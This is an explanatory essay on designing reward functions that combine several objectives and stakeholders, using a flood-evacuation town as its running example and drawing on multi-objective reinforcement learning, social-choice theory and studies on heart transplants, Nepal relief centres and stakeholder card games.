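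With a curve, the choice of zero also matters. Suppose the analyst scores residents moved from 0 to 400 instead of from 200 to 400, and doubles that attribute's weight relative to the others so that the exchange rates stay the same. A weighted sum ranks the four plans as before. With square roots, Fast now beats Phased by 31.2 to 30.4, although neither the plans nor the exchange rates have changed. The zero should therefore be a level that people regard as a serious failure, not just the worst level among the available plans. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) describes a similar problem with rewards that combine several moral objectives. These usually have no common scale, so the result depends on how the designer scales each one.

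The analyst should not add a curve that the manager hasn't confirmed. With her weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, Fast beats Assisted-first 65 to 60. If the analyst takes the square root of each score and keeps the same weights, Assisted-first wins 7.2 to 6.7. This curve implies that her rate of 50 residents for an hour changes along the range. The analyst can check this by asking her a few more indifference questions.

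### Averaging before or after scoring

With a curved function, it matters whether the software averages the possible outcomes before or after scoring them. Suppose a plan depends on which of three bridges floods first. The three possibilities are equally likely, and they lead to the same outcomes as Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor. The average score on each attribute is 50. With equal weights and square roots, there are two ways to rate this gamble:

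- **Average first:** √50 + √50 + √50 = 21.2
- **Score first:** (17.1 + 17.1 + 17.1) / 3 = 17.1

Phased scores 20.1, so it loses to the gamble if the software averages first and wins if the software scores first.

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, averaging the outcomes and then scoring the average gives the *scalarised expected return*, while scoring each outcome and then averaging the scores gives the *expected scalarised return*. Hayes and colleagues point out that the choice doesn't affect the learned policy when the scoring function is linear.

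For a single flood, planners should score each possible outcome before averaging, because residents will experience only one of them. If that outcome matches Fast, 200 residents are stranded, and it doesn't help them that more buses would have arrived if another bridge had failed. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends scoring first when the result of a single run matters, and averaging first when a policy runs many times and people benefit from its average result. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses the example of a treatment that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients.

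Repetition justifies averaging first only if the results also accumulate from one run to the next, according to Roijers and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024). Relief deliveries can meet this condition. A shelter that gets few blankets today can get more tomorrow, so an average over several days makes sense, at least for supplies that people can wait for. Deaths don't meet it, because a good evacuation next year won't help anyone who dies this year.

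*AETDICE* (2026) contains a small example with the same pattern as the flood town. A system chooses between two extreme actions and a balanced one, and scores the results by adding their logarithms. With unequal weights, a weighted sum of the results always favours one of the extremes. Averaging the results before scoring them favours an even mix of the two extremes, with a value of log 25. If the results are scored before averaging, that mix is worth only log 9, so the balanced action is best with a value of log 16.

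Planners should check whether their software averages possible outcomes before or after scoring them, because Hayes and colleagues found in 2021 that most multi-objective planning and learning methods averaged first and that researchers had neglected the alternative.

A curved function also requires the system to keep track of what has already happened. In an example from *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026), a system receives 4 points on one of two objectives at random, then chooses which objective gets another 4. Its final score is the lower of the two totals. With a record of where the first points went, it can give the next ones to the other objective and always score 4. Without that record, it chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2. A weighted sum wouldn't require the record, because 4 points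 would add the same amount to the score wherever the earlier ones went.

As Vamplew and Foale point out, the system still needs this information after training ends. A policy for the flood town might send the next bus to a care home or keep the hospital road clear, depending on how many residents have already reached safety. If the phone network fails, the control room may not have that number.

Filling the gap with an average doesn't work well. In the example, the average of the first reward is 2 points on each objective, which matches neither possible outcome and doesn't show where to put the next 4. Vamplew and Foale then add another first move that guarantees 3 points on each objective. A system that won't see its rewards should choose that move, because 3 is better than an average of 2. But a system trained with full information would make the original move and then have to guess. Planners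 should therefore train the software on the information they expect to have during a flood.

### Whether one number is enough

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is enough* (2021) that maximising a single number could be enough to produce intelligent behaviour. They wrote that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and treated learning from several rewards as a solution for special cases. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

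Phased rules out only a weighted sum of the original scores, so it isn't evidence for Vamplew and colleagues' position. A designer can calculate the sum of the square roots at the end of each simulated flood and give the system that number as its only reward. If the system also keeps track of the running totals, maximising its average reward is the same as scoring each flood before averaging, and it can learn to choose Phased. So a single reward number is enough in principle for one person with settled values and a single flood.

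Planners who want to average first need more than a single reward number. Averaging first gave the bridge gamble 21.2, more than any of the four plans. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, because a gamble's expected reward is the average of the rewards for its possible outcomes, and an average can't be higher than the highest of them.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about an animal that must gather food while keeping its risk within a limit. Its best policy may be to forage at random half of the time, whereas any single reward always has a best policy that involves no randomness. Disaster planners would have a similar goal if they wanted to minimise evacuation time while moving at least 300 residents *on average* over many floods. For a single flood, it would make more sense to require every plan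 to move at least 300 residents, instead of giving the number moved a weight.

A single total can hide the trade-offs behind it, as Ghasemi and Crowley also argue, so the town should record all three scores for every plan even if its software maximises the total.

The manager may also have no single ranking for the software to learn. She might say that she can't compare Fast and Corridor, which is different from finding them equally good. Systems that learn from people's choices commonly discard such answers. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats them as information. Its model allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. "Incomparable" becomes more likely when one option is much better on some objectives and much worse on others.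 Fast and Corridor are a clear case, since Fast scores 100 points more on evacuation time and 50 fewer on each of the other attributes.

The model estimates a separate reward for each objective, so it produces a set of Pareto-efficient policies for a person to choose from. It is harder to fit than a model with one reward. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that gives sensible answers in extreme cases can have a convex fitting error. The search for the best fit may therefore stop at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall.

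### What happens when a weight changes

It is hard to tell from a weight alone how much it will change a plan. In the evacuation model by Kim and colleagues, λ is the weight on evacuation time relative to people left without relief supplies. The model totals everyone's travel time in person-hours, so 1/λ is the number of person-hours that count as much as one person without supplies. The table gives the results when planners assign the routes.

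| λ | People without supplies | Total evacuation time (person-hours) | Person-hours equal to one person without supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,200 | 1,628,598 | time doesn't count |
| 0.01 | 7,234 | 88,350 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7,928 | 77,184 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 8,268 | 75,868 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 14,316 | 63,120 | 2 |
| 1 | 14,834 | 61,597 | 1 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.01 needs little thought about values, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 requires a value judgment because it saves about 12,700 person-hours of travel and leaves about 6,000 more people without supplies. That is roughly two hours of travel saved for each additional person who goes without. A manager who would refuse that trade-off should not set λ at 0.5, even if that number looks reasonable. These rates are approximate because the solver usually stopped early.

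The effect of a weight also depends on how people behave. When planners assign the routes, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 adds only about 500 people to the number without supplies. In another version of the model, where evacuees choose their own routes, the same change increases that number from 18,146 to 45,426. If a town tests its weights on simulated evacuees who follow instructions, it may get a very different result in a real evacuation.

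The evacuation time at least falls every time λ rises. If nothing else changes, an exact optimiser guarantees that the time will not increase. Suppose plan P is best at a low weight on time and plan Q is best at a higher weight. If Q took longer than P, raising the weight would penalise Q more than P, so Q could not have become the better plan.

Learning systems offer no such guarantee. Besides the danger penalty and the exit reward, the reward in *GPEvac*, the system that routes people to exits during a shooting, includes a penalty at each step that grows with the number of people still inside and a bonus if everybody gets out. The table gives the results for all five ratios tested.

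| Ratio of danger penalty to exit reward | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median exposure | 5.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 36.8 |

An exact optimiser that gave more weight to danger, with everything else unchanged, would not have increased people's exposure. This guarantee doesn't strictly apply here, because learning systems usually give less weight to later rewards and a change in the exit reward could also change the ratio. But the size of the increase at the highest ratio suggests that training failed to find the best policy for the reward. One possible reason is that keeping people hidden, as the system did there, avoids the penalty immediately, while the resulting exposure comes later and depends on where the shooter goes.

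Comparison with a simple rule can show when this has happened. *GPEvac* also tested a rule that sends people towards an exit if the route stays far enough from the shooter and otherwise moves them away from the shooter. Its average exposure was about 5.2 on a separate set of simulated shootings, and only one of the five ratios, 0.25, did better. A higher reward under new weights may not mean a safer evacuation, so planners who adjust a weight should then measure each objective directly and compare the result with a simple rule.

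They should also look at who bears the remaining danger. The penalty in *GPEvac* depends on the share of all occupants in each room, so 3 people in one room count a tenth as much as 30 people in another room equally close to the shooter. *GPEvac* warns that a policy trained this way might sacrifice a small group to protect the majority.

### Rewards written by a language model

Planners often state what they want in words, such as "give a bit more priority to people who live alone". Some researchers now use language models to turn such instructions into rewards. Eureka, for example, writes reward functions as code. The Decision-Language Model (DLM) writes the whole reward for allocating public-health resources, so a badly written one can undo the programme's original purpose.

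Xiong and Tambe (2025), in *VORTEX*, keep the organisation's existing reward and ask a language model only for small additions to it. Their system repeats four steps:

1. The language model reads the instruction and the results so far, and proposes a bonus or penalty for serving each kind of person.
2. The organisation's usual planning software adds these to the existing reward, finds the best plan and runs it.
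3. The system compares the result with the previous round, both on the original objective and on the share of resources going to the favoured group, and writes feedback in plain language.
4. It adds the feedback to the language model's instructions for the next round.

Xiong and Tambe tested VORTEX on two simulated problems, neither involving a disaster. In one, rangers patrolled against poachers. In the other, a health programme could phone up to 400 of 800 pregnant women each week to keep them engaged with care. The women differed in age, income and education, and the simulation specified how likely each kind of woman was to respond to a call.

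Women with low incomes received 22% of the calls without any added preference and 75% when the instruction favoured them. Every preference reduced the programme's performance on its original objective. Over five rounds, VORTEX was steadier than DLM, whose performance on that objective fell sharply in one round as it raised the favoured group's share.

VORTEX clearly changed who got the calls, but it's less clear that it followed the instruction. The stated preference was to favour certain women "slightly", and the prompt printed with the study set a target of 50%. The increase from 22% to 75% was more than slight and went well past the target.

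A printed log of another run, in which the instruction was to favour older women, raises doubts about the feedback. In the first round, the language model proposed a bonus of 0.02 for calling an older woman and a penalty of 0.01 for calling a younger one. The older women's share of the calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3%. The feedback stated that the plan had reached the 50% target, then recommended a larger bonus to reach it. In the second round, the language model proposed the same numbers, and the share was 54.0%. The small difference was presumably chance, so these two rounds don't show the system refining the reward function.

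Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX converges to a Pareto-efficient plan if the feedback points in the right direction, apart from random error or a limited bias, and if the planning software always finds the best plan for the reward it receives. The contradictory feedback in the log makes the first condition doubtful.

They also state, as a general theorem, that a plan is Pareto-efficient if and only if some weights make it the best. The flood town is a counterexample, and the theorem can fail even with two objectives. Suppose three plans score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45). The balanced plan is Pareto-efficient, but no weights make it the best, because under any weights that sum to 1 it scores 45 and one of the others scores at least 50.

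Weights can reach every Pareto-efficient plan only if the set of achievable results is *convex*, at least on its outer edge. This means that for any mixture of two plans, some available plan does at least as well on every objective. Xiong and Tambe assume that their measure of distance from the preferred distribution is convex. Later in the proof, they also assume that the whole problem is convex, but the theorem doesn't include this condition.

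The condition is reasonable for their health programme, which makes thousands of calls and can use one rule for some and another for the rest, so the average result is meaningful. A town with one flood and four plans can't mix the plans this way. It could pick one at random, but then it would be averaging first.

The bonus is itself a weight that somebody still chooses, although Xiong and Tambe present it as an advantage that planners don't have to specify one. The prompt suggested keeping each bonus between −0.02 and 0.02, and in the log the language model immediately used the top of that range. So the person who wrote the prompt may have had more influence on the trade-off than the planner who asked for the change.

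The analyst can still work out the exchange rate and check it with the planner. In this simulation, a woman who is engaged with care for a week adds 0.6 more to the reward than one who isn't. Calling an older woman instead of a younger one adds 0.03, so the software will make that switch even if it loses up to a twentieth of a week of engagement. A planner can accept or reject that figure much more easily than the word "slightly".

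## Combining the values of several people

A reward function built from the manager's answers reflects only the manager's values, but the flood town has three groups. Using each group's own weights in the additive score gives the plans the following scores.

| Group | Fast | Assisted-first | Corridor | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency managers | 65 | 60 | 25 | 45 |
| Care organisations | 25 | 65 | 60 | 45 |
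| Hospital and utilities | 60 | 25 | 65 | 45 |

Each group has a different favourite, and each favourite is another group's worst plan. All three groups put Phased third.

### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to combine the groups' values is to average their weights. Each attribute then gets a weight of one third (for evacuation time, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.33). With these weights, Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor again score 50 and Phased scores 45. Averaging the groups' scores gives the same result, because each score is a weighted sum.

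A technical choice, such as the scale used for scoring, can break this tie. If an engineer scores road access from 0 to 24 hours instead of from 4 to 24, the plans' scores on access become 58, 17, 100 and 54. With the weights still at one third, Assisted-first scores highest overall, at 55.6, ahead of Fast at 52.8 and Corridor at 50, even though the plans and people's wishes are the same as before.

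Part of the problem comes from keeping the old weights after the range has changed, which is a common mistake. If each group raises its access weight by a fifth to match the longer range, then rescales its weights to total 1, it ranks the plans as before. But the averages are then 53.6 for Assisted-first, 53.1 for Fast and 52.5 for Corridor, so the tie is still broken. Rescaling shrinks the gaps between plans in each group's scores, by about 11% for the hospital and utilities, 6% for the care organisations and 2% for the managers. The group that gives access the most weight therefore loses the most influence over the average.

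The result also depends on who counts as a group. If the planners had listed the hospital and the utilities as separate groups with the same values, Corridor would have won with 53.75, against 52.5 for Fast and 43.75 for Assisted-first. Planners should therefore settle the list of groups and the scales before anyone calculates a score.

### Majority voting and Arrow's theorem

Voting avoids these problems of scale because it uses only the order in which each group ranks the plans. Suppose the groups vote on two plans at a time:

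- Fast beats Assisted-first, with the votes of the managers and the hospital and utilities.
- Assisted-first beats Corridor, with the votes of the managers and the care organisations.
- Corridor beats Fast, with the votes of the care organisations and the hospital and utilities.

The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the town holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining plan, the plan that enters last wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the outcome. Choosing Phased doesn't solve the problem, since it loses to each of the other plans by two votes to one.

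The town's numbers are designed to produce this cycle. If three voters ranked three plans at random, it would happen once in 18 times.

The *Borda count* gives points for each place in a ranking. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, Fast, Assisted-first and Corridor tie on 5 points and Phased gets 3. Now suppose somebody proposes a fifth plan, similar to Fast, that takes 6.4 hours, moves 200 residents and keeps the road open for 13 hours. Every group considers it worse than Fast. But with five plans, first place is worth 4 points, and Fast wins with 8, ahead of Corridor with 7 and Assisted-first with 6.

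The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule for turning several people's rankings into one group ranking can avoid all such problems. In the modern version of his theorem, no such rule can meet all five conditions in the table below when there are at least three options and at least two people (but not infinitely many). For each condition, the table also gives a method that does not meet it.

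| Condition | What it requires | A method that gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any rankings allowed | The rule works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting only on options along a single scale |
| Coherent result | The group ranking covers every pair of options and has no cycles | Majority voting on pairs |
| Unanimity | If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the group | A fixed legal order of priorities |
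| Independence | The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two | The Borda count |
| No dictator | No one person's preferences always prevail | An incident commander who decides alone |

The first method in the table is useful when the options can be ordered along a single scale. Suppose the groups only have to decide whether to order the evacuation 12, 9 or 6 hours before the flood. If each group has a favourite time and likes other times less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting can't produce a cycle. With three groups, the middle of their three favourite times wins. Whole plans can rarely be ordered this way because they differ in several ways at once.

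Averaging weights uses information that rankings leave out. The managers prefer Fast to Assisted-first by only 5 points, while the care organisations prefer Assisted-first to Fast by 40. Averaging violates Arrow's independence condition, because the group's order of two plans can change when these gaps change, even if everybody still ranks the two plans the same way. Giving up that condition seems reasonable if the gaps mean something. However, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers one plan to another isn't enough to escape Arrow's result. One person's scores must also be comparable with another's.

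### The case for adding scores

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for adding people's scores. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, judges a gamble by scoring every possible outcome and averaging the scores, weighted by probability. He also assumed that if everybody considers two gambles equally good, the group should too. Harsanyi proved that the group's score must then be a weighted sum of the individual scores, plus a constant.

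The gamble on which bridge floods first shows why. It is equally likely to have the same outcome as Fast, Assisted-first or Corridor. Each group's average score is 50 for the gamble and 45 for Phased, so all three groups would prefer the gamble if their scores also reflect their attitudes to risk. If the town instead judges each outcome by the score of the worst-off group, every outcome of the gamble gets 25 and Phased gets 45, so the town would reject a gamble that every group prefers. If it averages each group's scores before looking for the lowest, the gamble gets 50, but averaging first breaks Harsanyi's assumption about how the group as a whole judges gambles. Adding the groups' scores avoids both problems, with 150 for the gamble and 135 for Phased.

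Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may have good reason not to judge gambles this way. If one bus is left and two care homes have equal claims to it, many people would consider it fairer to toss a coin than to send the bus to the dispatcher's preferred home. But if the total score is the same whichever home gets the bus, a sum gives no reason to prefer the coin toss.

Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine how much each person's score should count. In 1953, Harsanyi had argued separately for weighting each person equally, because someone with an equal chance of being any member of society would choose the option with the highest average utility. The flood town gives equal weight to organisations rather than people, so if one organisation represents far more people than another, each person in it counts for less.

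### Whether one group's points equal another's

A more basic objection is that one person's points may not be comparable with another's. If the care organisations double all their scores, they still rank every plan and every gamble the same way. But Assisted-first now has the highest total, with 215 points against 210 for Corridor and 175 for Fast. The groups' choices can't show which version of the scores is right.

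Making each group's weights add up to 1 assumes that moving everything from its worst to its best listed level is equally important to every group. The care organisations might be trying to prevent deaths while another group is trying to avoid a difficult week, yet both would have the same total weight.

Converting the scores into a tangible unit doesn't solve the problem. An hour of evacuation time is worth 7.5 points to the managers, 1.25 to the care organisations and 3.75 to the hospital and utilities. The analyst can divide each group's scores by its points per hour to convert them to hours, then add them up. But the same calculation works with residents moved or hours of road access.

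| Common unit | Fast | Assisted-first | Corridor | Phased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of evacuation time | 44.7 | 66.7 | **68.7** | 54.0 |
| Residents moved | **1,717** | 1,117 | 1,667 | 1,350 |
| Hours of road access | 166.7 | **171.7** | 111.7 | 135.0 |

Each unit for expressing people's scores favours a different group. If the analyst uses hours of evacuation time, a group that cares little about evacuation time gets very large scores, because it would accept many extra hours in return for anything else it values. Using money would favour the rich for the same reason.

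Harsanyi thought that people could compare how much is at stake for each side by imagining themselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. People do this all the time, for instance when they give up a seat on a bus. The comparison is still a judgment, and the planners should make it openly and explain it to the groups.

### Averaging weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used averaging to build a reward function for allocating donor hearts in the United States. They asked people to compare results for the whole system instead of choosing between patients. One option might gain 9.7 years of life per donor heart and another 10.4, and the two would also differ in waiting-list deaths, fairness and transport.

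The 26 people who finished answered about 40 such questions each. Another 22 gave up after about eight questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates, so the weights don't represent patients or the public.

| Objective | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| One-year survival among patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 0.20 |
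| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance the heart travels | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Zilberstein and colleagues give two main reasons for using the mean of the participants' weights. First, maximising a score with the average weights also maximises the participants' average score, which is Harsanyi's sum with everybody counting equally. Second, errors don't accumulate. If each person's estimated weights are within a certain distance of their true weights, the average is within that distance of the true average.

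They acknowledge that averaging people's weights requires a common scale. The method they describe scales each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, and they note that making the weights themselves add up to 1 would also work. The two scalings can give different results. Suppose one person cares only about the first of three attributes and another cares equally about all three. If each person's weights add up to 1, the first attribute's average weight is 0.67. If their squares add up to 1, it is 0.58 after the analyst rescales the averages to total 1.

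An average weight can also be close to hardly anyone's actual weight. For the objective concerning patients who are hard to match, the standard deviation of the weights is larger than their mean. Since weights can't be negative, a few people probably gave this objective a lot of weight while most gave it very little.

The researchers then trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it in a simulation based on patients and donors from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the score that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66% for the current US policy. But this is a weak test of averaging, because the new policy did better than the current one on every objective except distance, which had an average weight of only 0.04. Most participants would probably prefer the new policy no matter how their values were combined. Even a policy that always chose the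 patient with the most years of life to gain, ignoring the other objectives, achieved 92%. The flood town's choice is much harder because every plan is some group's worst or third choice.

### The worst-off group and the Nash product

A sum, like the average for the three shelters, does not account for who goes short, so the town could instead choose the plan with the highest score for its worst-off group. Under this rule, the town would choose Phased, whose worst-off group scores 45, compared with 25 under each of the other plans.

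The *Nash product* is a compromise between the two approaches. It comes from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, which multiplies together each party's gain over what it would get if the talks failed. The product favours plans with more even gains, but still counts gains to the groups that are better off. The result depends on the baseline the analyst uses to measure gains.

| Rule | Fast | Assisted-first | Corridor | Phased |
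|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 150 | 150 | 150 | 135 |
| Score of the worst-off group | 25 | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Nash product, measured from 0 | 97,500 | 97,500 | 97,500 | 91,125 |
| Nash product, measured from 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,000 |

A score of 0 means the worst listed level on everything, which is worse than any of the four plans. A score of 25 is what each group gets from its least favourite plan. The Phased plan wins if the starting point is above about 7.6 for every group and loses if it is below.

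In Nash's theory, the starting point is what would happen without an agreement. If the emergency managers have the authority to carry out Fast when the talks fail, the groups start from 65, 25 and 60. Every other plan is worse for the managers, so they have no reason to agree to one and the town ends up with Fast. The Nash product can therefore favour whoever controls the fallback. This may be a realistic prediction of how the talks would go, but it isn't obviously fair to the care organisations.

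These rules also require different comparisons between groups. Doubling the care organisations' scores changes the winner under the sum, but not under the Nash product if the analyst also doubles their score for the fallback. Adding 25 points to all their scores raises every plan's total equally, so it doesn't affect the winner under the sum. But it changes the winner under the worst-off rule, because Fast's lowest score becomes 50 while Phased's stays at 45. The sum therefore requires points that are worth the same to every group, while the worst-off rule requires the analyst to establish which group is worse off. The Nash product requires neither comparison, but it makes the choice between two plans depend on a third, the fallback.

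The town should decide which rule it considers fair before it sees the scores. Otherwise each group can argue for the rule that selects its preferred plan.

### When people also disagree about the facts

All these calculations assume the groups agree about what each plan will do. If they don't, combining their values can give strange results. Suppose two advisers are asked whether to evacuate a district.

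| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a flood | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Benefit of evacuating if it floods | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a false alarm | 80 | 1 | 40.5 |

Adviser 1 thinks a false alarm would be terrible but is nearly sure the flood will come. The expected gain from evacuating is

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 80) = 1

Adviser 2 doubts that the flood will come but hardly minds a false alarm, so the expected gain is

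(0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 1) = 0.1

Both advisers favour evacuating. But if the analyst averages their probabilities and their values separately, the result is

(0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 40.5) = −15.25

and the software recommends staying, against the advice of both.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this problem also affects methods other than simple averaging. They considered methods that combine people's probabilities and values separately, then choose the option with the best expected result. If such a method accepts any probability everyone agrees on and never overrules a unanimous choice, it must take all its probabilities from one person. Philippe Mongin showed in 1995 that the problem is broader. When people differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, a group that maximises its own expected score can't respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one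 member's views.

But it isn't clear that the group should always respect such agreement. Mongin later called it *spurious unanimity* when people agree on a choice only because their disagreements about facts and values cancel out. The two advisers can't both be right about the flood. If its probability is really 0.1, evacuating is a very bad choice by adviser 1's own values, with an expected result of −71. Averaging the advisers' final results of 1 and 0.1 would preserve their recommendation but would still rely on two incompatible forecasts.

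In practice, the town should first settle the facts as far as possible, by leaving the probability of a flood to hydrologists and having the advisers discuss why their own estimates differ so much. Once the probability is agreed, the town can apply whichever rule it has chosen for combining values. With the average values in the table, for example, evacuating is worthwhile if the flood is more than about 80% likely. If the hydrologists disagree, the planners should check whether the recommendation changes from one forecast to another.

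### Ranges of weights in Nepal

Planners can keep the whole range of people's weights instead of reducing them to one average. *Supporting group decision makers to locate temporary relief distribution centres* (Baharmand, Comes and Lauras, 2020) does this in a study of the response to the 2015 Nepal earthquake. The UN World Food Programme planned to deliver 20-day food rations to about 1.1 million people over two months and had to decide where to put temporary distribution centres.

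Baharmand and colleagues' model searched for plans that would meet as much of the need as possible, quickly and cheaply. It found 27 Pareto-efficient plans, and they compared the 22 that met at least about 85% of the need. They also asked 30 practitioners, by questionnaire, to compare the three objectives in pairs. Seventeen replied, and two were excluded because their answers were inconsistent. The other 15 practitioners' answers gave weights of 0.25 to 0.50 for meeting need, 0.15 to 0.40 for cost and 0.30 to 0.60 for speed.

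A computer then drew 1,000 random sets of weights from these ranges and scored every plan with each set. The plan that met 88% of the need in 52 days scored highest. It still scored highest when the researchers let each weight vary from 0 to 1, so its rank didn't depend much on whose weights they used.

Two other plans were close contenders for second place: one met 90% of the need in 53 days, and the other met 86% in 54 days but cost 3.3% less. Baharmand and colleagues found that the trade-off between cost and time considerably affected the choice of centres when the weight on meeting need was 0.4 or less. Within that range, the cheaper plan ranked higher if cost had more weight than time. They call this kind of threshold a tipping point, and a group can use it to see which disagreements could change the decision.

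Planners who draw weights at random but compare only the plans' average scores are still averaging the weights. Because the score is a weighted sum, a plan's average score over all the draws equals its score under the average of the weights drawn. The individual draws also show how often the ranking of plans changes, and under which weights.

The flood town can find its tipping points without a computer. Fast beats Assisted-first whenever residents who need help have a weight below one third. Assisted-first beats Corridor whenever road access has a weight below one third, and Corridor beats Fast whenever evacuation time does. The managers give residents 0.3 and the care organisations give them 0.6, so the groups' disagreement about residents matters to the choice between Fast and Assisted-first. If the care organisations lowered their weight to 0.4, it would make no difference to that choice.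 The town should therefore discuss whether moving 200 more residents deserves more than a third of the total weight, which is a much easier question than what all the weights should be. (Phased never wins in this analysis, since no weights can select it.)

Baharmand and colleagues tested the approach in Oslo in 2018 with eight people from different humanitarian organisations, randomly split into two groups of four. Both groups had an hour to choose a plan for the Nepal case and could see all the efficient plans. One group also saw the scores and tipping points, and it decided in 73% less time. It chose the plan with the second-highest score, which met 90% of the need in 53 days. The other group chose a plan with a middling score, which met 92% in 55 days.

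Only one group saw the scores and only one did not, so the difference in speed could be due to the people in each group. The group that saw the scores chose a high-scoring plan, which is unsurprising. More interestingly, neither group chose the top plan. Both preferred to meet more of the need, even if it took longer. One possible reason is that practitioners were asked in the questionnaire about importance in general, without a description of a particular disaster or how much the plans differed, so the weights may have understated how much people would care about reaching another 2% or 4% of the need. The group with the scores lost little by departing from the top plan, since its own plan used the same distribution centres.

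### Negotiating the weights

The groups can also work out a shared set of weights themselves. In *Engaging and Conflict-Resolution preference elicitation in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Yeganegi, Komendantova and Danielson (2025) argue that averaging individual rankings leaves conflicts unaddressed and gives people no chance to discuss their concerns. They designed a card game for setting priorities in disaster planning, based on Jean Simos's method, in which people arrange cards to show how important each criterion is.

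In the first stage, the participants silently arrange cards in order of importance. Each card stands for a criterion, which might be damaged buildings, displaced households or the cost of protection. In the second stage, they place other cards between neighbouring criteria to show how much more important one is than the next. In the printed example, a "slightly more important" criterion is one rank above the next, a "considerably more important" one is two ranks above, and a "much more important" one is three. The ranks provide the weights.

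Every participant gets the same number of moves, so a few forceful people can't dominate the game. Moves are limited and become fewer as the game continues, so participants have to give way on criteria they care less about to protect those they care about most. They can also explain their concerns and try to persuade each other in a round of open discussion.

In the flood town, the emergency managers could give up their small weight on road access in return for more weight on evacuation time. Groups can't make such trades when an analyst averages their weights afterwards. But the cards need to state the ranges, such as "200 to 400 residents moved". The groups should also know the tipping points, because a hard-won compromise may not change which plan is chosen.

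The game is part of MEDiate, a European project with test sites in Oslo, Nice, Essex and Múlaþing in Iceland. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where the game's designers work, also ran it as a workshop at the project's general assembly in Delft in October 2024, using an imaginary city-wide disaster. Yeganegi and colleagues report that participants at each test site reached a common solution, though their discussions differed. They give no participant numbers or measurements, so it's hard to judge whether people still supported the solution a month later or had accepted it only because they had no moves left.

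Ghavami, Maleki and Arentze (2019), in *A multi-agent assisted approach for spatial Group Decision Support Systems*, also proposed having software agents negotiate the weights on the stakeholders' behalf. Baharmand and colleagues point out that eliciting each stakeholder's preferences beforehand still takes time, and that the negotiation may never reach an agreement.

The card game may not produce agreement either, and Yeganegi and colleagues don't claim that negotiation guarantees it. Their method can also measure how much conflict remains, which planners should report together with the weights. If the managers and the care organisations still disagree about whether residents deserve more than a third of the weight, a single set of weights would hide that disagreement, even though the choice between Fast and Assisted-first depends on it.

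## Why disagreement about the reward function can persist

Workshops and tipping points help most when people could agree if they discussed the right question for long enough. Some disagreements would persist even then, and planners can spend months collecting data that can't resolve them. So before arranging another meeting, planners should find out exactly what the groups disagree about.

### What people disagree about

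In the flood town, the disagreement could concern any of five subjects.

| Subject | Example | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The managers expect the hospital road to flood within 6 hours, and the utilities expect it to stay dry for 20. | Measuring the road's height and improving the flood model |
| Weights | The managers give residents who need help a weight of 0.3, and the care organisations give them 0.6. | A compromise, if both sides want one |
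| What counts as a harm | The care organisations regard moving a resident against her will as a harm even if she arrives safely. The managers count only deaths and injuries. | Argument, but no measurement |
| Whether a trade-off is permissible at all | Opening a sluice would save 300 homes in the centre but flood a hamlet of 12 homes that would otherwise stay dry. | Argument, or a law that forbids it |
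| Who has authority | The county orders everybody out, and the hospital insists that only its own doctors can decide to move patients. | A statute, an agreement or a court |

A reward function is *contested* if some stakeholders reject it for reasons that more information would not remove. A dispute about when the road will flood doesn't make a reward function contested, but any of the other four disputes can.

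Real disputes often mix these subjects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should handle conflicting values, points out that facts may not resolve a disagreement that is partly about which facts matter. The town could count the residents who left under protest, for example, but the number would mean little to anyone who doesn't consider forced removal a harm.

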